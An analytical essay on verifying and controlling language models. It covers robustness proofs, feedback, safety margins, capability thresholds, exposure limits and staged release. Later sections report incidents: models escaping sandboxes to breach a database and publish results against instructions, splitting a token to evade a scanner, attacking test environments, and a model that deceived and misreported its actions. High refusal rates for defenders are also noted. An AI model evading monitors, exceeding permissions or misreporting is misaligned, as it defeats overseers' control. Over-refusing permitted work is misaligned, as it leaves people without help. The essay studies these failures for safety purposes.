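For a language model, the most obvious counterpart to a small change in a picture is a small change in the vectors that represent the tokens. The proof would then cover every set of vectors within a certain distance of the original prompt, but only some of those vectors belong to real tokens. If the distance is smaller than the gap between each token's vector and its nearest neighbour, the original prompt is the only text within that distance, so the proof would apply to rounding errors but not to any other sentence a user could type.

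Increasing the distance brings in other prompts, but not necessarily those with the same meaning. Whether a sentence falls within the region depends on where the model places its tokens, so the region may include "The bridge is unsafe" before it includes "You can safely drive across the bridge". A paraphrase also often has a different number of tokens, so its vectors can't be matched one to one with those of the original. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could raise the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Those rewordings were close in meaning but often far apart as sequences of tokens.

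A verifier can list the permitted changes to an input instead of using a distance. If each of ten words in a prompt can take any of five synonyms, there are about 10 million versions, and methods that bound the model's outputs for many inputs at once might cover them without running each one. With 20 such words, there are nearly 100 trillion versions. Even a complete proof would cover only swaps from that list, so it would not apply if a user restructured the question, split it into two sentences or made a spelling mistake.

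Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees against other kinds of change. For text, that could mean replacing or deleting words at random in many copies of the input and taking the model's most common answer. This is easiest when the model chooses from a short list of answers. Essays are seldom identical, so somebody would have to sort them into categories before counting them. The correct answer would also have to remain the most common one despite the noise, and deleting words at random will sometimes remove a "not" and reverse the meaning of the input.

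### Why harm is hard to write down

The aircraft networks' inputs and outputs have a clear physical meaning, so engineers can specify "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of distances and "no conflict" as a comparison between the network's scores. Zhou and colleagues observe that a general-purpose AI system has no such specification to verify it against.

Harm often depends on facts that are not in the text. A command to erase a disk is routine on a test machine but could be disastrous in a hospital. A nurse and a murderer could use identical words to ask how a poison works, and the same description may help either of them. Proving that a model never gives a harmful answer would require a mathematical rule that separates these cases, and people who study them carefully still disagree about some of them.

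A developer could use a second neural network as the rule and try to prove that it never flags the first network's answers as harmful. But the proof would show only that the second network never flags an answer, and that network makes mistakes. The first network might even have learned to produce the harmful answers that the second one misses.

Longer answers also make proofs harder. An image classifier runs once and produces a label, but a chatbot runs again for each token, so a proof about its finished answer has to cover every continuation it could generate.

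Some narrower rules are easy to state, for example that a customer service agent never refunds more than £100. A few lines of ordinary code between the language model and the payment system can reject any larger refund. Engineers can verify that this code works whatever the model writes, so they don't have to prove that the model itself obeys the rule.

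## Feedback and safety margins as ways to control an unpredictable system

A payment system that rejects every refund above £100 gives its owner some control over a language model, in the sense of keeping outcomes within acceptable bounds. The owner doesn't need to know beforehand what the model will write.

Prediction and control are each possible without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it. A thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees without predicting when somebody will open a window.

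### Commands in advance and feedback

Feedback is a way to control a system by measuring what has happened, correcting it, and measuring again. Another way is to decide all the commands beforehand, as with a washing machine that runs for 40 minutes however dirty the clothes are.

Suppose an operator wants to keep some quantity at zero, but any deviation doubles at every step. He can measure the deviation to within 0.001 and can add or subtract any amount. If he measures once and sets all his commands in advance, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps and about 1,000 after 20. If he measures at every step and subtracts twice the deviation he sees, each measurement error doubles only once before the next correction removes it. After the first correction, the deviation never exceeds 0.002, although the underlying system is as unstable as before.

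In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this distinction to AI systems themselves. It argues that a superintelligent AI could not plan to take over the world through a chain of events started by one carefully chosen remark, as some people imagine, because some of the links would be chaotic. Nobody can plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces either, but a player with fast reactions can still do well. Forecasters can't predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, yet AI Impacts thinks people could partly control it by adjusting their actions every day, for example by seeding clouds. The limit on planning is therefore much less reassuring when an AI agent can act repeatedly and see the results.

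Feedback works only if a person or system detects the error. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose in fluent prose may produce no sign of the error. There must also be time to act. If the operator's measurements arrive nine steps late, the deviation can reach about 1 instead of 0.002. An agent that makes 100 changes a minute will have made 6,000 by the time a person checks its log an hour later.

The effects must also be reversible, or at least small enough to accept. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't recall confidential data that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, as when a bank holds large payments for a day so that staff have time to cancel them. Pan and colleagues similarly aim for AI systems whose failures remain detectable, limited in severity and recoverable.

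### Small corrections in a sensitive system

Sensitivity to small changes makes a system hard to predict, but it can also make the system easy to steer. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed this for chaotic systems in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system keeps passing close to states in which it would repeat itself if nothing disturbed it. Their method waits until the system comes near one of these states, then keeps it there with small adjustments.

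A standard example of chaos starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

with r set to 3.9. The values jump about between roughly 0.1 and 0.98. If x is about 0.7436, the rule returns the same number, but any small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step. If x is 0.001 too high, the next value will be 0.0019 too low.

Raising r to 3.91 for a single step cancels this error almost exactly. If the controller can change r by no more than 0.04, about 1%, it can correct deviations of up to 0.004. It can wait for x to enter that range on its own, which typically happens within a few hundred steps.

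The controller still has to measure x at every step and know how the system responds nearby. If he stops, a deviation of 0.0001 will have grown too large for him to correct after about six steps.

The method doesn't apply directly to a language model. Ordinary text generation isn't chaotic in the strict sense, and nobody can change a token by 1%. But a few extra tokens in a prompt can have a large effect on what the model writes next. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) found this by applying control theory to three open models. It treats the text so far as the state of the system and the tokens a person can add as the control input. An output is reachable if some control input makes the model produce it, but typing the output into the text doesn't count.

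For each test, the researchers took a passage of Wikipedia text and chose a target token. They then searched for a sequence of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the article | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% in all three models |
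| A token picked evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7B |

The first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. All these shares are minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked.

Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the target tokens the researchers reached, the number of added tokens needed had little to do with how unlikely the target was at first. A model may therefore readily produce an output after the right short prompt even if it almost never does so in ordinary use.

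Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on steering a single unit of self-attention, called a head. If the fixed text pushes the head's output too far from the desired direction, no control input of a given length can cancel the push. Longer control inputs can cancel larger pushes.

These models are from 2023 and much smaller than today's leading systems, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is also far from showing that developers can control a chatbot. It tested only the next token, not a finished answer. More importantly, the researchers searched for a new prompt for each passage and target, whereas a developer has to write one set of instructions that works in thousands of future conversations.

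Attackers can use the same sensitivity to prompts, so whether it helps or harms control depends on who can write the prompt. To find control inputs of four or more tokens, Bhargava and colleagues used a search method that other researchers had developed to make safety-trained models produce objectionable content.

Sensitivity to small input changes also affects how developers should correct mistakes. In the chaotic example, a small increase in r is known to lower the error, but a developer who rewords a prompt to fix one bad answer seldom knows what the new wording will do to other answers. Stopping the model or restoring the previous version is more reliable, because the effect doesn't depend on how the model responds to new wording.

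### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Some writers argue that people can't control advanced AI because they can't predict it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. Someone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

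The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a person might still predict many of them. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision must be able to work it out unaided. Someone with two identical calculators can use one to predict what the other will display without being able to do the sum. Similarly, someone with a copy of a deterministic model and the exact prompt can predict the model's output. Predicting an agent's later actions is harder, since it would also require a copy of everything the agent interacts with.

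Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions and can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, as the beginner does at chess. He also quotes writers who think much about a superintelligence would be predictable. Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics exclude some outcomes, and Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world became.

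Yampolskiy repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of his argument that people can't control advanced AI. But restricting a system's actions can work whatever the system decides, if every action it can still take is acceptable. For example, a chess program that can make only legal moves will never take two turns in a row, and its opponent can be sure of this without predicting its moves.

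The more capable a system is, the harder it is to know which of its actions are acceptable. Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together, and an agent may know facts that people don't. Yampolskiy describes agents that could succeed through strategies nobody would recognise in advance as successful. A tenth-century king could hardly have listed everything that a visitor from the twentieth century should be forbidden to do. This is a strong objection to giving a superintelligence wide powers and a list of prohibitions, but a much weaker objection to using a system that can choose only from a few actions whose effects people understand.

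Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but that people can still try to make AI safer. Engineers would say much the same about aircraft, which are never perfectly safe either.

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use it to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and they add that engineers can avoid the problem by building systems from operations they have already proved to be aligned.

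*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, describes another proof, which shows that perfect control is impossible because some commands refer to themselves. For example, no machine can obey the order "Disobey this order". The survey notes that this proof applies only to explicit control, in which a machine carries out orders literally. A machine's owner can still keep it within safe bounds even if some orders make no sense.

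### Rules that fit every test so far

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Arvan (2025) compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The results of every test before that date fit both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one, and it doesn't require the system to be smarter than people.

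Since infinitely many such rules fit any set of tests, Arvan concludes that researchers can't establish that a model is aligned, meaning its behaviour follows human values. He says a proof in his paper in the journal *AI & Society* shows that alignment is a "fool's errand".

A question posted online, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible?*, points out that gravity raises the same problem. Everything we have observed fits both the theory that gravity always works and the theory that it will stop working in 2030. We reject the second theory because two theories can fit the evidence equally well without being equally probable. Suppose someone thinks, before any tests, that the truthful rule is 999 times as probable as the treacherous one. If every test would have the same result under both rules, the truthful rule is still 999 times as probable afterwards. The tests don't help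 to choose between the rules, as Arvan says, but there may be other grounds for choosing.

The person who posted the question reasonably doubts that this is enough for AI, because training can have complex unintended consequences. Physicists know of nothing that would make gravity depend on the date, but some leading models have behaved differently after writing that a scenario looked like a test. The probability of a treacherous rule depends on what training tends to produce, which researchers have to investigate by experiment rather than by counting the rules that fit the data.

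One person who replied pointed out that engineers don't rely on tests alone. In 1994, a fault in the Pentium chip's division circuit cost Intel 475 million dollars, and the company turned to formal verification. There are about 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers to divide, too many to test, but according to the reply, Intel has not had another major recall because of a design error. Good behaviour has no exact definition, as division does, so this example shows only that assurance can be possible even when there are too many cases to test.

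Researchers can also look inside the model. If two rules have produced identical behaviour so far but will produce different behaviour later, they must correspond to different weights. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) attributes to Yampolskiy and others the claim that understanding how training data shapes a model may be intractable. In response, it points to sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret, and argues that the open question is how much understanding is achievable. Arvan denies that such work has revealed what models are really learning. Nobody has shown that it would reliably expose a rule like his, but an argument based on matching behaviour can't rule out that possibility.

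Arvan proposes treating AI much as societies treat people, using police, military and social practices to encourage good behaviour and deter bad. A cashier's past behaviour is also consistent with infinitely many rules, including being honest only until an unusually large sum is within reach. Shops limit how much cash is in the till and count it every evening, without trying to prove that the cashier is honest.

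This combines a limit with feedback, and it works because the shop can survive the first theft. People might not survive the first betrayal by an AI with power over humanity. Deterrence would also work only if the threat of punishment affected the AI's behaviour. Arvan's example is therefore a good reason not to give an AI that much power, but a much weaker reason to think that people can't control systems whose failures they can detect and correct.

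### What a safety margin needs

Engineers rarely know exactly how much load a structure will carry or exactly when it will fail, so they keep the expected load well below the expected limit. They usually express this as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = load at which failure is expected ÷ greatest load allowed in use

If engineers expect a cable to break at 10 tonnes and allow it to carry 2, the factor of safety is 5. The safety margin is the difference between the two loads, 8 tonnes.

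How much a safety factor protects depends on how uncertain the engineers are about the load and strength. Suppose a cable's strength averages 10 tonnes and its load averages 5, a safety factor of 2. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 5,000. If the standard deviations are 2 tonnes, that rises to about one case in 26.

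A safety margin needs a quantity that people can measure, a known limit and some warning before failure. For a cable, the quantity is its load, and engineers can find the limit by pulling similar cables until they break. A steel cable may also stretch or fray before it breaks, which gives an inspector time to replace it. Glass can shatter with almost no warning, so a margin for glass depends much more on knowing the limit accurately.

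Language models often resemble glass in this respect. Prompts have no obvious measure of load equivalent to tonnes, and a model that handles one wording correctly may fail on a similar one, so it can lack the continuity that Parnas thought made traditional products trustworthy. Some failures give a warning, such as the small but measurable probabilities that Jones, Tong and colleagues used in their forecasts. However, a model that misbehaves only after one exact phrase may give none.

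A margin also gives people time to correct a fault, though perhaps less than they expect. If a fault doubles every hour and the limit is eight times its present size, operators have three hours. Doubling the limit gives them only one more hour.

### Abstaining when the answer is close

With greedy decoding, a tiny shift in the logits can change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A developer can add a safety margin by having the software abstain and pass the question to a person when the logits for the two answers are close.

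Let d be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Suppose the software answers "Yes" if d is above 0.5, answers "No" if d is below −0.5, and otherwise abstains. A rewording that changes d by less than 1 may turn an answer into an abstention, but it can't turn "Yes" into "No". A small change in d can still change the output near either threshold, but switching between an answer and an abstention does less harm than switching between "Yes" and "No".

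This works only if the developer knows how far a rewording can move d. Nobody has a useful guaranteed limit on that change for large language models. In one small model that Liu and Chu tested, the log probability differed by 2.49 on average between two prompts with the same meaning. A total band of 1 would probably have been too narrow for that model, but a wider band would have sent more questions to people.

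Abstaining also doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network's wrong answers to adversarial digits had an average confidence of 97.6%. At least three quarters of those answers must therefore have had a confidence above 90%, so a model that abstained below that level would still have given them.

In longer texts, the logit gap often reflects a choice of wording, as it did with "Queens, New York" and "New York City". A false statement can also have a wide gap at every token. A developer may do better to ask the model the same question in several wordings and withhold the answer if the responses disagree about the facts. This would detect unstable answers but not a mistake the model makes every time.

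Abstaining well can still be useful. The program that predicted GPT-3's failures, for example, avoided nearly half of them and lost few correct answers. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers should consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This is reasonable if waiting is safe, but a self-driving car can't wait for advice in the middle of a junction, so its designers must provide another safe action, such as pulling over.

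### Acting before a dangerous capability arrives

Developers of leading models use another kind of margin, based on what a model could do, so they don't have to predict what it will do. They try to have safeguards ready before a model can cause severe harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under most of these policies, developers define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them.

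Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the margin explicitly. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions, for example by helping with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. It also sets "alert thresholds", intended to warn when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Since April 2026, the framework has included "tracked" levels for significant risks that arise at lower capabilities.

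When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes extra safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, wrote that it also applies some safeguards as a normal part of development, before a model reaches a critical level.

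Google calls the distance between the two levels a safety buffer and says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if rapid progress makes the buffer too small. The framework gives no formula, but a simple calculation shows why speed matters:

smallest safe buffer = rate of progress × (time between tests + time needed to add safeguards)

Suppose scores on a test of hacking ability rise by 2 points a month. If the developer tests every three months and needs four months to add safeguards, the buffer must be at least 14 points. If scores rise twice as fast, it must be at least 28 points. The calculation assumes steady progress, but a single new model could raise scores by more than the whole buffer.

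This kind of margin only partly meets the requirements. Test scores are measurable, but they are an imperfect guide to what a determined user can get a model to do. The limit is also uncertain, because nobody has observed the score at which severe harm becomes possible. Google admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Sensitivity to prompts also makes the scores less reliable. In Su and colleagues' tests, changing a single separator could shift GPT-4o's score by more than 45 points, so a badly formatted test could understate a dangerous capability by much more than 14 points. Google tries to reduce this problem by giving models extra tools and computing power during the tests.

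OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development of a Critical one. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing.

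In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level in cybersecurity. A safety margin requires a company to act on such evidence without waiting for proof. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the changes to OpenAI's safety rules also followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model. A margin that controls only the timing of a model's release can't prevent harm the model causes before then.

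A company can also change its policy. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports.

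### Limiting exposure

Developers who can't predict which action will fail can still limit how many actions a system takes before someone checks the results. A system's exposure includes the number of uses, its permissions and the harm it could do. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in miles for a car, and in hours of work or tool calls for an agent. Without such a count, developers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents.

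Suppose an agent passes 30,000 independent tests, drawn at random from its expected use, without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 in 10,000. The number of actions it can take before a review is then

actions before review = tolerable number of expected failures ÷ upper bound on the failure rate

If an agent fails once per 10,000 actions in tests, and one expected failure is tolerable, it can take 10,000 actions. But real use may differ from the tests, so a cautious developer might divide by ten and allow only 1,000.

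The tenfold margin is a judgement, because the test results don't show how much real use will differ from the tests. In the earlier example of the hospital's chatbot, the failure rate rose to five times the bound from testing, which a tenfold margin would have covered. The margin wouldn't protect a system from an attacker who had found a prompt that caused a failure every time.

One expected failure is an average, so the actual number could be higher. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions would be 63%, and the chance of two or more would be 26%. In 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%.

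These probabilities assume that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If 100 copies of an agent share the limit of 1,000 actions, the expected number of failures is the same, but many could happen at once. The software must also enforce the limit by stopping the agent, since an agent taking 100 actions a minute reaches 1,000 in ten minutes.

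Developers can limit the harm from each action without knowing the failure rate. If an agent can refund no more than £100 at a time, 1,000 refunds can't cost more than £100,000, even if every one is a mistake. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent instructions as careful as those for a junior operator, but no more authority than an untrusted account.

The calculation allows very little use when a failure would be serious:

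| Tolerable expected failures before review | Actions allowed after 30,000 clean tests | Actions allowed with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 |

Even in the first row, a developer using the tenfold margin needs 30 clean tests for each action. That may be practical for an agent that approves a few large loans a day, but a chatbot that answers millions of routine questions would need a much higher tolerance for failure. In the last row, 30,000 tests justify a single action. If that action could do great, irreversible harm, the developer would need much stronger evidence than these tests or have to forbid it.

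## The argument for conservative deployment

Before release, a developer often can't run enough tests to justify wide use of an AI system, but real use also produces evidence. The argument for conservative deployment is that developers should gather this evidence while the system can do little harm:

1. Tests don't closely show how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Some failures are very costly or impossible to reverse.
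3. A clean set of tests limits the failure rate only under certain assumptions, such as that the tests resemble actual use.
4. Developers can raise a system's exposure in steps, and each step provides new evidence.

Exposure should therefore start low and rise only as evidence of safety accumulates. Slow release delays benefits as well as harm, so this conclusion also depends on how the two compare.

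### How much depends on sensitivity

Only the first premise depends on sensitivity, and only partly. If rewording a prompt can change what a model does, passing a test is weaker evidence of how the model will respond to similar prompts. But tests would be imperfect even if a model treated every paraphrase identically, because users ask about things that testers never thought of, and some models behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

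The other premises would hold even if small input changes never caused large changes in behaviour. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file does irreversible damage, whether the cause was a stray space in the prompt or a misunderstanding. The rule of three gives the same upper bound on the failure rate however the failures are distributed across inputs. Whether a developer can increase exposure in steps depends mostly on who controls access to the system.

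Drug companies use the same argument. They give a new medicine to a few volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands. They would do this even if the body's response always rose smoothly with the dose, because they don't know beforehand what the side effects will be. So evidence that current models are less sensitive to small input changes than people once thought weakens one reason for caution but doesn't refute the argument for conservative deployment.

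Official documents also give reasons for caution that have little to do with sensitivity. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses sensitivity more directly. It will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers will have to make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they will also have to guard against inputs designed to make a model err, including adversarial examples. The article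 sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require developers to release systems in stages.

People and ordinary software are unpredictable too, and we usually hire people and install software cautiously. Learner drivers start with an instructor beside them, new surgeons assist before they operate, and software companies often send an update to a small share of users first. The comparison therefore supports expanding the use of AI in steps. Critics of conservative deployment could better use it to argue against holding AI to a much stricter standard than the people who now do the same work.

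Every copy of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of misremembering a certain dose. On average ten will get it wrong, and usually between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model with a 1% chance of having learned the wrong dose, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all of them get it wrong.

### How staged release works

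OpenAI has released models in stages since 2019. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had been unsure whether people would use its language model GPT-2 for purposes such as phishing, so it released a family of models gradually and checked the effects after each stage. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

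In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of the more capable GPT-3 private and let customers use the model through its own servers. A developer can close accounts on its servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI explained that it could not easily predict what people would do with the model, and that it could not adjust access to an openly released one if harmful uses appeared.

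OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, the company is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated computing environments without live internet access. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on its training to behave well and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

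The first stage of deployment needs restricted permissions as well as few users, because a model that only employees can use may still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models that weren't publicly available in that form escaped from a test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such incidents to a plane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

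Each stage also needs monitoring and a way to stop. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to more of its models' activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

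In September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a flaw in the network settings to reach a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported.

OpenAI has since built a central switch called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem. If the switch breaks down, it blocks all requests until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that the switch already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon extend to the rest.

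### How large each step can be

The rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 3/n after n uses without a failure, so it gives a rough guide to how fast use can expand. If the next stage has k times as many uses as all the earlier stages combined, developers should expect at most about 3k failures in it, regardless of n.

| Size of next stage, compared with all earlier use | Upper bound on expected failures in that stage | Stages needed to go from 1,000 uses to a million |
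|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 | 73 |
| Equal | 3 | 10 |
| Nine times | 27 | 3 |

A company can expand a film recommendation program tenfold at a time, because 27 bad suggestions do little harm. If one failure could kill somebody, even expanding by a tenth at a time may be too much without other evidence. The calculation also assumes that new users resemble earlier ones. A company's own engineers are an unusual group, so their experience is a weak guide to what the public will ask.

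Small releases work best against failures that are fairly common. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a system fails once in a million uses, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. If the developer allows a million uses at once, the expected number of failures is about 101. Allowing 5,000 uses first, and expanding to the full million only if none of them fails, reduces that number to about 2, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would get through the first stage only 0.7% of the time.

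But small releases reveal little about rare catastrophes. If the worse possibility in this example were one failure in 100,000 uses, the first stage would have only a 5% chance of revealing it. Some failures also can't happen until a system is widely used. For example, 100,000 trading agents running the same model could all sell at once and crash share prices, even though ten such agents might have no effect on them.

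Evidence from earlier models has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Years of experience with smaller models may therefore not predict how a larger one will behave.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, objects to fixing problems only as they appear. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks this will fail once AI agents act autonomously, and he wants several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. His objection is strongest where the first failure could be a disaster. In those cases, the fourth premise helps little, and developers have to restrict what the system can do or find evidence that doesn't come from using it.

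### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release in which the first stage went wrong. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results to GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its results. The disclosure was harmless, but OpenAI could not reverse it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

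In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a password-like token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model explicitly wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so software that checked actions one at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

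OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

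OpenAI's stated reason was misconduct that its tests had missed. Earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying. None of the published examples depended on a small change in wording. OpenAI's conclusion that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" supports the first premise, but it isn't based on sensitivity to small input changes.

### Astra and its successor

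In other cases, a model's abilities were the reason for caution. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking skills, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for delaying Astra. In August the company suspected that the model met the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by September it had concluded that it did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

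OpenAI decided to release Astra but restrict its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company also held back some training, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

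*Path to Astra* names two dangers: criminals might use the model, and the model might itself take unauthorised actions. To measure the second, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If there were 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

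A different test put the two models in the opposite order. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be right, because the tests measured different behaviour. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result could reasonably, but wrongly, have expected Astra to do better in the institute's test too.

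OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes reported its actions inaccurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint explains was between the model's improved persistence on difficult tasks and the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

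In this case, testing before release worked as intended by finding a problem that was common enough to detect while few people could use the model. Under the argument for conservative deployment, tests are still useful, but passing them is not enough to justify unrestricted use.

### What waiting costs

Caution also prevents useful work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders already faced high refusal rates from leading models. If a model refuses to help defenders find a security flaw, an attacker may find it first.

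A simple calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose a medical program would save 20 lives a month, but there is a 1% chance that it has a fault which would kill 500 people before anyone noticed. If a delay were certain to reveal the fault, then

longest worthwhile delay = chance of a fault × deaths it would cause ÷ lives saved per month

The expected loss from the fault is 5 lives, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts about a week or less. A staged release gives up less than a complete delay, because the first users benefit while the developer collects evidence.

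One objection to conservative deployment is that, without a stopping rule, it would prevent any deployment. No amount of testing brings the chance of a fault to zero, so somebody who imagines a large enough disaster can always justify more delay. If the fault could kill five million people, for example, the same formula would justify waiting about 200 years. One answer is to reduce the possible harm, such as by letting the program recommend treatments to doctors but not order them.

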